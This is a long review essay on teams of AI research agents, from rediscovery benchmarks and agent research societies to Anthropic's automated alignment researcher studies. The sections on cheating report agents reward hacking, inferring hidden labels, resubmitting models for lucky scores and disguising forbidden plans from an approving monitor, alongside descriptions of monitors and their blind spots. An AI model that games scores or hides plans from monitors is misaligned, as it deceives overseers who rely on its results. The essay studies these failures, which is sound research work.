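Du and Chung tested the agents on three recent papers that a leading machine learning conference had selected for oral presentation. They divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts, then gave the agents the paper's main question and experimental setup without its results or web access. They measured success by how many parts the agents rediscovered with supporting evidence. The comparison systems were Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a lead agent delegates to others, and AI Scientist-v2, which searches through possible experiments under central control. The range for AI Scientist-v2 covers versions running on three different models.

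| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI trained to play a box-pushing puzzle form internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How does a recurrent neural network represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

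The gaps are large on all three questions. A GPT-5.5 agent did the grading, but it only checked reports against a fixed list of findings, which is much easier than judging quality in general. A blinded human expert mostly agreed with its grades. The models may have seen some of these papers in training, and turning off web access doesn't remove what they remember. But memory alone can't explain Station's lead, because the comparison systems ran on the same families of models and did badly.

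It is less clear which parts of Station account for its lead. On the puzzle question, removing both the Supervisor and the Meta Reflection lowered the score from 75.8% to 57.9%, still three times the best comparison score, so most of the lead on that question must come from something else. It could be the archive, the freedom to choose directions, or the mix of models, since Station ran three Gemini agents, two Claude agents and one GPT agent together, while each comparison system used one model. Du and Chung matched total experiment time, which, as with AutoScientists, doesn't guarantee that the systems used the same number of tokens.

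Station's agents did best on the first steps of each investigation. In the puzzle task, they usually found where the game-playing AI represented its future moves, but they had trouble using this to change its behaviour, and they didn't discover that it plans forwards from the start and backwards from the goal. In the recurrent network task, they often worked on improving the network's memory instead of explaining how it forgets, which is another, milder case of the streetlight effect.

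Du and Chung also gave Station two questions without a known answer. One concerned subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up a trait from another through training data that seem unrelated to the trait. Some of the agents' findings closely matched papers that human researchers released after the models' training cutoff, and the agents proposed a new explanation for cases where the trait fails to transfer. These matches are better evidence of discovery than the rediscovery scores, because the models could not have remembered the answers. However, Du and Chung searched the agents' output by hand for promising findings, and they ran each question only once. They conclude that agents can make meaningful progress on open-ended questions in a suitable environment, but remain substantially behind human researchers. The agents spent considerable effort on directions that people found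 uninteresting.

### Competing for compute

With thousands of agents, duplicated work becomes a serious problem. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, cite a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates. Their remedy is to copy how scientific research is funded. A human "mayor" announces a call for proposals with a budget, and a few hundred "principal investigator" agents each decide whether to apply. Three judge agents score the proposals separately for method, value and boldness, and the winners receive computing time and direct a group of about a hundred agents. Some investigators are "skeptics" who apply for funds to replicate or refute other results and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check.

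Asaria and colleagues at the company Transformer Lab report that about ten thousand agents have done research in their system. The mayor asked for better ways to train language models, and the laboratories in the system settled on "growth", building a large model out of a smaller trained one. One laboratory reported that growth reaches the same quality with about 30% less compute, even counting the compute used to train the small model. Other laboratories tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor opened another call to settle it.

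A research community can reasonably produce an unresolved disagreement, which a system designed to output one confident report might have hidden. But Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with a central planner or an unorganized swarm using the same compute, and no outsiders have reviewed the papers. The society's ten thousand agents and disputed 30% saving are therefore weak evidence that its institutions helped.

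### Two thousand agents on one dataset

OpenAI used fewer agents, about two thousand, in a much simpler arrangement. It announced the project, a collaboration with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the biomedical institute Scripps Research, in *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026). The data came from mouse brains. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) explains that scientists had disrupted 1,947 genes linked to disease and measured gene activity in about 7.7 million cells. The next step is to work out what each disruption did and whether anything in the literature explains it.

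The project gave this job to 1,946 agents. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 032*, a newsletter on AI in science, that each took one part of the dataset. The agents analysed how the cells responded, searched for relevant papers and connected the two. The system then combined their work into a "reasoning atlas" linking genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible mechanisms, according to *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技. This division of work is much like that of Anthropic's agents looking up board members. There is little sign that the project's agents corrected or built on one another's ideas.

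The analysis took 32 minutes. The researchers estimate that a person would need months to a year, but EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) points out that they calculated this from assumed reading times and did not time anyone. In a blinded comparison of 20 pairs of reports, experts made 60 judgements. They preferred the many-agent version in 45, the single-agent version in 10, and neither in 5.

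Human experts clearly preferred the reports written by many agents. But in the largest workload the many agents cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11, so the experts were probably comparing a well-researched report with a thinly researched one. The result supports using many agents when the reading won't fit into one context. It doesn't show that the explanations are correct, because an expert can prefer a report with more references even if its main idea is wrong.

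The project has not yet tested its leads in the laboratory. In one lead, disrupting the gene Dctn1 was associated with higher activity in genes for making cholesterol. The researchers suggest a link between cholesterol transport and the death of nerve cells, but say experiments are needed to test it.

A search by Anthropic in September 2026 got one step further. 爱范儿's *AI新药摸到返老还童门槛？* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, selected 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those to 20. An agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats near one of the enzymes, in a virus that infects bacteria. The repeats resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic's scientists then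 showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA, as CRISPR's do. Nobody yet knows what the system does in the virus or whether it can cut DNA. Scientists had seen related enzymes before but had not noticed the repeats. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the announcement caused some controversy.

### A conference with AI authors and reviewers

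At Agents4Science, the October 2025 conference that accepted Trehan and Chopra's paper, AI systems did most of the writing and the first round of reviewing. Human reviewers then assessed the top submissions. The conference accepted 48 of 314 papers, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025). Screening papers with AI first saves people a lot of reading, but they might never see a good paper that the AI reviewers rated poorly.

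Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist at Stanford who reviewed for the conference, found the papers technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". She added that technical skill can hide poor scientific judgement. The economist Min Min Fong, who used AI to study towing fees in San Francisco, said it sped up the computation but repeatedly gave the wrong date for a change in the city's rules. She found the mistake only by checking the original source. However, one of the conference's three top papers began as an idea from ChatGPT, after an engineer at Upwork described the kinds of problem the company deals with.

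These are impressions from a few participants, and they concern models from 2025. A much larger study in 2026 measured some of the same qualities.

### 936 agents in 35 laboratories

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which 936 agents working for 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace for twelve weeks in 2026. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints, led the project, and Markus Buehler of SciAgents was among the senior authors. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models, wrote 936 studies, created 229 chat rooms and reviewed one another's work. Most of the studies trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

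Some of the agents' habits would be welcome in human science. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own work before publishing it. Only 22.6% of all studies reported that their main hypothesis was right. Other agents cited negative results as often as positive ones after both began to earn the same credit. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

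*Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the AI scientists produced more rigorous research than humans but far fewer new concepts. The claim about rigour comes from a comparison with 202 matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models read the full texts without the authors' names and scored them on a ten-point scale.

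| Quality | Average score of agent papers minus human papers |
|---|---|
| Claim calibration (whether claims go no further than the evidence) | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which ran a structured pipeline for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. This suggests that a well-designed procedure made one laboratory's research more rigorous, at least as judged by two language models. It is not much evidence that a large community of agents has the same effect.

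Those raters are a weak point of the comparison. Removing the authors' names prevents a rater from favouring a famous university, but a language model may still favour prose that resembles its own or a paper that lists its limitations in the expected places. Running the raters on Gemini while most of the authors ran on Claude reduces the bias towards similar prose but doesn't eliminate it. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the novelty scores in particular. In that study, 6,749 scientists rated the novelty, likely truth and other qualities of ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, and giving the judges access to literature or telling them to act as scientists helped little. The 0.39-point gap in novelty could therefore be much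 larger or smaller if experts rated the papers.

A second comparison shows a much larger gap. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which means training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 human papers on continual learning from major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. And 76% of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only found something wrong in a test setup that the agents had built themselves.

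This comparison is harsh on the agents because conferences select for new methods that beat old ones, whereas the agents' archive rewarded negative results. Many human projects that don't produce such a method never reach a conference. Comparing the agents with everything that human researchers try in twelve weeks would narrow the gap but probably not close it, because when agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

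The shared record does not seem to have helped much with this. Citation chains between the agents' papers were no longer than chance would produce, which suggests that the agents seldom built on each other's work over several steps. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. AutoScientists and AgentRxiv rely on agents seeing what has worked so far. That may suit a benchmark where the early leader really is ahead, but it may be harmful in research where nobody knows yet which approach is best. Asaria and colleagues try to avoid the problem by having their laboratories present results at occasional conferences instead of continuously.

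### Misreading null results

Many of the agents' experiments found no significant difference. Of 552 abstracts that reported such a null result, 68% treated it as proof that no effect existed.

The arithmetic example shows why this is a mistake. Suppose the model trained on easy problems first answers 54 of 100 test questions correctly, and the model trained in random order answers 48 of another 100. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of

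$$\sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{100} + \frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{100}} \approx 0.07,$$

or about 7 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −8 to +20 points. The difference is not significant, so the experiment has not shown that the order matters. But an improvement of 15 points would also be consistent with the data, and an agent that writes "the order of the problems has no effect" has claimed something the experiment can't support. To conclude that any effect is small, it would need a much larger test.

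Human researchers make this mistake too, and Maier gives no rate for human papers. It still casts some doubt on the blinded ratings, in which the agents' largest advantage was in claim calibration. The agents' own journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. The figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the ratings covered only a sample of the papers, but a Gemini model that reads a cautious-sounding abstract may well miss that the paper's central inference is wrong.

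When agents share a record, a false report of "no effect" can discourage every later reader from pursuing that direction. Recording failures saves work only if the agents can tell a failed idea from an experiment that was too small to detect an effect. Some agents even mistook a technical fault for a finding when they plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

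### Referees who read and referees who run code

One of the 35 laboratories founded the Journal of Agent Research in the study's last week. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. In one test, its referees received only the text of 16 drafts with a known flaw and 16 corrected versions that disclosed the limitation. They objected to the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts and raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions.

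The referees objected to about 70% of the flawed drafts, but they objected to drafts without the flaw almost as often. If half of an editor's submissions had the flaw, an objection would raise the probability of a flaw from 50% to only 52%, because 11 of every 21 objections would concern a flawed draft. The sample was only 16 pairs, so the true figure could be better. In a separate test, all 21 text-only judge configurations failed a simple sanity check that used text with scrambled words.

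Referees did better when they could look at the code. During a pause in the normal reviewing, the agent editing the journal read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program that checked answers had access to the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. The third submission's code replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

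A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 they had called minor. Reading the text therefore helped the referees identify possible problems and judge their severity, but the editor had to run the code to find out which problems were real.

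Running the code mainly catches mismatches between a paper and what its programs did. An abstract can misread a null result even when every number in it is correct, and finding that error requires a referee that doesn't make the same mistake. Maier reports that the agents shared blind spots because many of them ran on the same model families.

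## What have teams of agents achieved in alignment research?

Anthropic has twice given teams of Claude agents, which it calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), an alignment problem whose solutions could be scored automatically. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. In August, teams of five looked for training methods that would make small models less deceptive, less sycophantic or harder to trick. The revised paper on that work is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). In both studies the agents beat human researchers on the chosen score, but the terms of the comparisons favoured the agents, and Anthropic, which reported the results, also sells the model.

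### Training a strong model on weak labels

In the April study, the weak teacher had half a billion parameters and its student had four billion. The main task was to read two chatbot replies and predict which one people preferred.

The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR. In the earlier example, where the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling for a student trained on correct labels is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the student scores $60 + 0.23 \times 20 = 64.6\%$, and a PGR of 0.97 means it scores 79.4%. Even a student with a PGR of 0.97 would get about a fifth of the questions wrong, because PGR is measured against the 80% ceiling.

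Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, such as training only on the labels the teacher was most confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with the human researchers' code and tools for training models. The correct labels were on a separate server. An agent could send the server its student's predictions any number of times and received a PGR each time. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code so the others could reuse it. After five days and a combined 800 hours of agent time, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The project cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

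Many of the agents' methods are easy to understand. One trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate, and reached a PGR of 0.68. A more unusual method reached 0.75 by keeping only the examples whose weak labels matched how the student already grouped similar texts internally. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful directions to fail.

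The comparison between the agents' score of 0.97 and the two researchers' 0.23 was uneven. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day would put in about 112 hours in a week, compared with the agents' 800. The agents could also score their methods an unlimited number of times, which gave them more chances to get a good result by luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect became a validation set, data used to choose between methods. Luck is unlikely to explain most of such a large gap, but a fair estimate of the agents' advantage would require giving people the same server, the same freedom and a similar number of hours.

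### Different starting points

In the run that reached 0.97, each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, or to change how much weight each training example gets. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without any suggestions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), these agents reached almost three times the human baseline, which would be a PGR a little below 0.69. They also improved more slowly than the agents that were given suggestions.

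The undirected agents soon settled on similar ideas. To measure this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, including self-training (in which the student learns from its own predictions), data filtering and distillation. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families that the agents were working on at each moment:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working in family $i$. If all nine agents work on self-training, the entropy is 0 bits. If each works in a different family, it is $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits. With seven agents on self-training and one in each of two other families, it is

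$$\tfrac{7}{9}\log_2\tfrac{9}{7} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{9}\log_2 9 \approx 1.0 \text{ bit}.$$

Entropy fell quickly in the undirected team and stayed higher in the directed one. It depends on how finely the ideas are divided into families and does not measure their quality, so nine bad ideas from nine families would have the highest possible entropy for a team of that size.

Wen and colleagues conclude that different starting points make the search much more efficient. That is plausible, but they ran only one team of each kind. One of the nine suggestions may also have pointed towards an especially good method, in which case some of the improvement came from the knowledge of the people who wrote the list rather than from variety.

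More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. The researchers tried a fixed workflow in which every agent had to propose ideas, plan, write code, run a small test, train the model in full and analyse the results. Agents with no set workflow did better because they could first run a small experiment to check whether an idea's main assumption was true. Giving the agents a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also worked badly. Many of the ideas were variations on self-training, and others sounded principled but failed in practice. Rounds of debate over the pool reduced this repetition but did not eliminate it. The researchers made these observations during development runs and did not confirm them at full scale.

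They may not apply to a system like Co-Scientist, whose agents cannot run experiments. An agent that gets a score within hours has more to gain from changing its plan than one that cannot test its ideas.

### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

A method that fits one dataset closely may not work well on others, so Wen and colleagues tested two of the best methods on mathematics and coding problems, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate on code.

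Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct, then trains the student on the corrected estimates. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they elicited the larger model's preferences too crudely, since they asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B.

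Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but the full study reports that it had reached a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 therefore seems never to have been tried in production. There is no evidence yet that the agents' ideas can work at scale, though one failed attempt with one method is not strong evidence that they can't. Wen and colleagues also say that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they are given.

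### Cheating on the April task

The agents also engaged in reward hacking, raising their scores in ways that had nothing to do with weak supervision. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, where the student was supposed to judge whether a program was right, an agent ran the program instead. Some agents trained the same method many times with different random seeds and kept the best result. Others worked out hidden labels by comparing the scores of nearly identical submissions.

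Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Capping submissions stopped the cheating only when the cap was very strict, such as ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. Testing on a new dataset does not always expose the cheating. On mathematics and code, some shortcuts worked just as well on the harder test questions meant to reveal them.

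### A stricter system for the August study

Chen and colleagues built a system that makes several of these tricks harder. It works on one alignment failure at a time, such as sycophancy, in one small open model that shows that failure.

Four "librarian" agents start by searching the literature. One covers general safety training, another covers methods for the failure in question, a third covers its causes and how to measure it, and the last looks for recent related work. They summarize each method they find in enough detail for another agent to reproduce it.

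Five research agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel. Each agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of everything the team has tried, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes a short paper about the best one. The paper explains why the method should work, cites at least five earlier works, and sets out the training objective, data and settings. In an example aimed at reducing sycophancy, the small model answers a question and receives a templated objection, "Are you sure?" The model then writes one reply that keeps its answer and another that gives in. Training makes the first reply more likely relative to the second.

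The paper contains no results because the agent has not trained anything yet. The system freezes the text at this point and later posts it unchanged beside the score, so the agent can't invent a new rationale afterwards. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for a similar reason. A team can still try 150 methods and have one succeed by chance, but the leaderboard at least shows the other 149.

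Two monitors, also running on Opus 4.8, check the method before training. One reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark questions, takes training data from the research agent itself, or uses a larger model to generate data. The other compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ in any important way. If the agent edits the code after approval, it has to apply again.

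Training takes about 30 minutes on a single chip. The agent then submits the model, and a separate program tests it on questions the agent isn't permitted to read. In April the agents had submitted lists of answers, so they could change a few and watch the score. This is harder when an agent submits a whole model and gets back only overall scores. The result goes on the team's forum with a copy of the code, and the agent starts its next attempt in a fresh session with a file of notes on what it has tried. The run ends after 48 hours or when the scores stop improving.

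### Scores on ten alignment failures

Each failure has three to five benchmarks that the agents try to improve. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covers:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

This resembles PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling. The system combines results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean is $(0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{1/3} = 40\%$. A method scores zero if at least one benchmark does not improve.

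The table gives the score of the best accepted method for each failure, as Chen and colleagues first reported it.

| Alignment failure | What the small model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
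| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
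| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

The agents were trying to raise these scores, so other tests matter more. Each failure also had a benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and the chosen ones still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

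Petri, an auditing tool, provided a more independent test because it doesn't use the benchmarks' questions. One language model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour, converses with the model under test, and passes the transcript to a judge. The agents' methods reduced bad behaviour for almost every kind of failure and conversation length. The results still depend on a Claude model's judgement, since both the auditor and the judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

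On Petri, which scores models from 1 to 10 with lower being safer, the winning methods did little or no better than methods from the middle of the leaderboards. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, the middling method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The difference between the two methods is within the margin of error, so the later leaderboard gains seem to have added little honesty. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middling method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of the two failures. They suggest that the benchmarks may have stopped being informative, that such small models may have reached their limit, or that the gains may continue too slowly to see in so small a test.

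Using several benchmarks was important. When a team had only one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0% on another prompt-injection benchmark, and it made results worse on a third.

### What the fixes cost

To check that a safety method doesn't make the model worse at other things, the system tests general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions, and rejects the method if the drop is statistically significant. Each test has only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop usually has to exceed 11 to 13 percentage points to be detected. The check rules out a collapse, but it can miss a loss of ten points, which could matter a good deal to users. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The first version of the paper described the methods as "preserving general capability",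 and the revised abstract adds the word "largely".

A model can also appear safer by refusing to answer. Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion, using Petri to score ten kinds of harm at once. The average harm score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 in the first model and from 6.54 to 4.30 in the second. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method had a combined score of 21.6, while a rejected method reached 48.0. The model it produced was better on nine of the ten harms, but it refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. Without the refusal check, agents would have ranked higher for making the model less helpful, and the team's progress would have looked more than twice as large.

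### The human researchers

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety wrote 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and trained each one three times. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. This took the five agents 6.4 hours on average, working in parallel, or about 32 hours of agent time.

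The human researchers could not test or revise their ideas. This was a severe handicap because the score falls to zero if one benchmark fails to improve. An agent that scored zero could repair its method on the next attempt. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. The best human idea for jailbreaks closed 10% of the gap, compared with 67% for the agents. For sycophancy, the best human idea closed 12%, compared with 26% for the agents.

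The agents' score is also the best of about 150 noisy results, which biases it upwards. Anthropic highlights a comparison on deception in which the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. However, the 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. The agents' method did only 20% better than the best human proposal for deception.

Both methods trained the model to answer a question under pressure as it would answer the plain question, using the model's own honest answers as examples. The agents' version added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. An experienced researcher with a few days and access to the scores might well have found a similar refinement.

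Chen and colleagues see this as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. This arrangement is attractive because an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

### Do diverse ideas help?

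The August study seems to contradict the finding that agents do better with different starting points. Thirty teams that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that chose their own direction. All five agents on each team given an idea received the same one.

The researchers then tested variety directly, on jailbreaks. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea to share, and seven received five different ideas, one for each agent. All three groups reached similar scores, with the unguided teams slightly ahead. The five different ideas widened the search at first. The entropy of these teams' methods across eight families began at 1.9 bits, out of a maximum of $\log_2 8 = 3$, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all three groups ended near 0.4 bits.

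Chen and colleagues also report that breadth did not track performance in the ten main runs, where diversity stayed roughly level or declined slightly while scores kept rising. This is weaker evidence than the jailbreak experiment, because a best-so-far score can't fall, whatever happens to diversity, and the comparison can't show how a broader team would have done on the same problem.

Neither study tested why the results differ. What follows are possible explanations that fit the two papers.

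In April, the successful starting points were vague suggestions, and the agents worked out the details from their experiments. In August, each agent started with a complete method, which it had to implement faithfully before trying anything else. The April researchers had found that giving agents specific ideas worked badly, so the August result may reflect the detailed instructions more than the variety.

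The problems also left different amounts of room for new ideas. The best existing method for the April task had a PGR of only 0.23, so there was a lot to gain from trying other approaches. Several of the August failures had well-known remedies in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one answer to another. If the standard approach is good, agents lose little by all refining it. The 30-minute training limit also narrowed the choice of methods, since it ruled out most uses of reinforcement learning.

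Chance may also be part of the explanation. The April comparison had one team on each side, while the August jailbreak experiment had seven, so the August result deserves more confidence, but only for detailed ideas on a problem with established methods. Testing several teams with vague directions and several with none on weak-to-strong training would help show whether the original effect was real.

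In a smaller experiment, the August researchers accepted only methods that a language model judged surprising. The benchmark scores matched or beat those of an ordinary run. In the Petri audits, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy. An unusual idea can evidently be worth pursuing even when the team would not have chosen it, but two runs are too few to tell how often this is the case.

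### Which parts of the system matter?

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and let the agents work on sycophancy again. They compared the best score each version reached after 150 methods.

| Version of the system | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Everything available | 23.3% |
| No forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| No internet, but a literature review prepared in advance | 29.4% |
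| No internet and no literature review | 20.7% |

The table doesn't establish whether the forum is very useful, useless or mildly harmful. Each score comes from a single run, and when the researchers repeated a version, its results varied by more than the differences in the table. The forum appears to add about six points and the literature review nearly nine, but removing internet access also appears to add six, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues call the ordering suggestive, which may overstate the evidence.

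Restricting the kinds of training that the agents could propose made a larger difference. Teams that could use only ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, never closed more than 6.0% of the sycophancy gap. Allowing one additional technique, which keeps the model's outputs close to those of a frozen copy, raised the best result to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the best result was 26.4%. These were also single runs, but the difference between 6% and 26% is harder to attribute to chance. For sycophancy, at least, the choice of training objective seems to have mattered more than that of data.

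### Claude Sonnet 5 trains Claude Opus 4.8

In all of these experiments, a capable model worked to improve much weaker ones. In an early test of a weaker model improving a stronger one, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial training with examples relevant to alignment, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method, and it had to reduce all ten failures without making any of them significantly worse.

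In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Anthropic describes this set as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

The 65% figure compares two different jobs. Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve scores on an audit of ten failures, the same audit used to calculate the 65%, while production training has to cover many kinds of behaviour that the audit doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning afterwards, and they say the result does not directly apply to alignment as a whole. The result makes it credible that a small, well-chosen dataset can fix much of what a known audit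 detects, even in a production-scale model. It falls far short of showing that a weaker model could align a successor whose failures nobody has thought to measure.

### Cheating in August

After the runs, a monitoring system read the agents' actions and written reasoning in sections and scored each section for suspicious behaviour. Opus 4.8 then reviewed every flagged case in full. It confirmed attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%.

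In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approves methods. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

The true rate may be higher, because the model that did the checking is from the same family as the agents and may share their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most attempts, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that later models may not. The 2.4% rate also doesn't show that agents became more honest after April, because the task, the model and the rules had all changed.

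These results all come from problems where solutions can be scored. Chen and colleagues say their findings may not extend to the hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

### Was it the team?

Neither study compares a team with a single agent that has the same total budget. One agent might have done as well as the nine agents in the April study if given 800 hours. The closest comparison is the August run without a forum, in which five agents made the same number of attempts but could not read one another's results. That run scored lower, but it was a single, very noisy run.

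Newer papers compare teams with agents working alone on other kinds of task. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that small teams sharing a forum usually beat the same number of independent agents on 12 scored problems, from formal proofs to fast code for graphics chips. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team made a program 2.13 times as fast for $300, while a single Claude agent with the same budget made it 1.65 times as fast. None of these tasks was alignment research, so the nine agents' PGR of 0.97 could still be due more to 800 hours of experiments than to communication between the agents.

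## Do several agents beat one model given the same resources?

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's PACE, from November 2026, gives a way to separate what a team gains by communicating from what it gains by using more compute. Suppose that a single greedy answer is right with probability $p_G$, and a team is right with probability $p_A$. Let $f$ be the best accuracy that anyone could get from the team's budget without letting one line of reasoning read another, for example by voting over many samples, thinking for longer or mixing the two. Then

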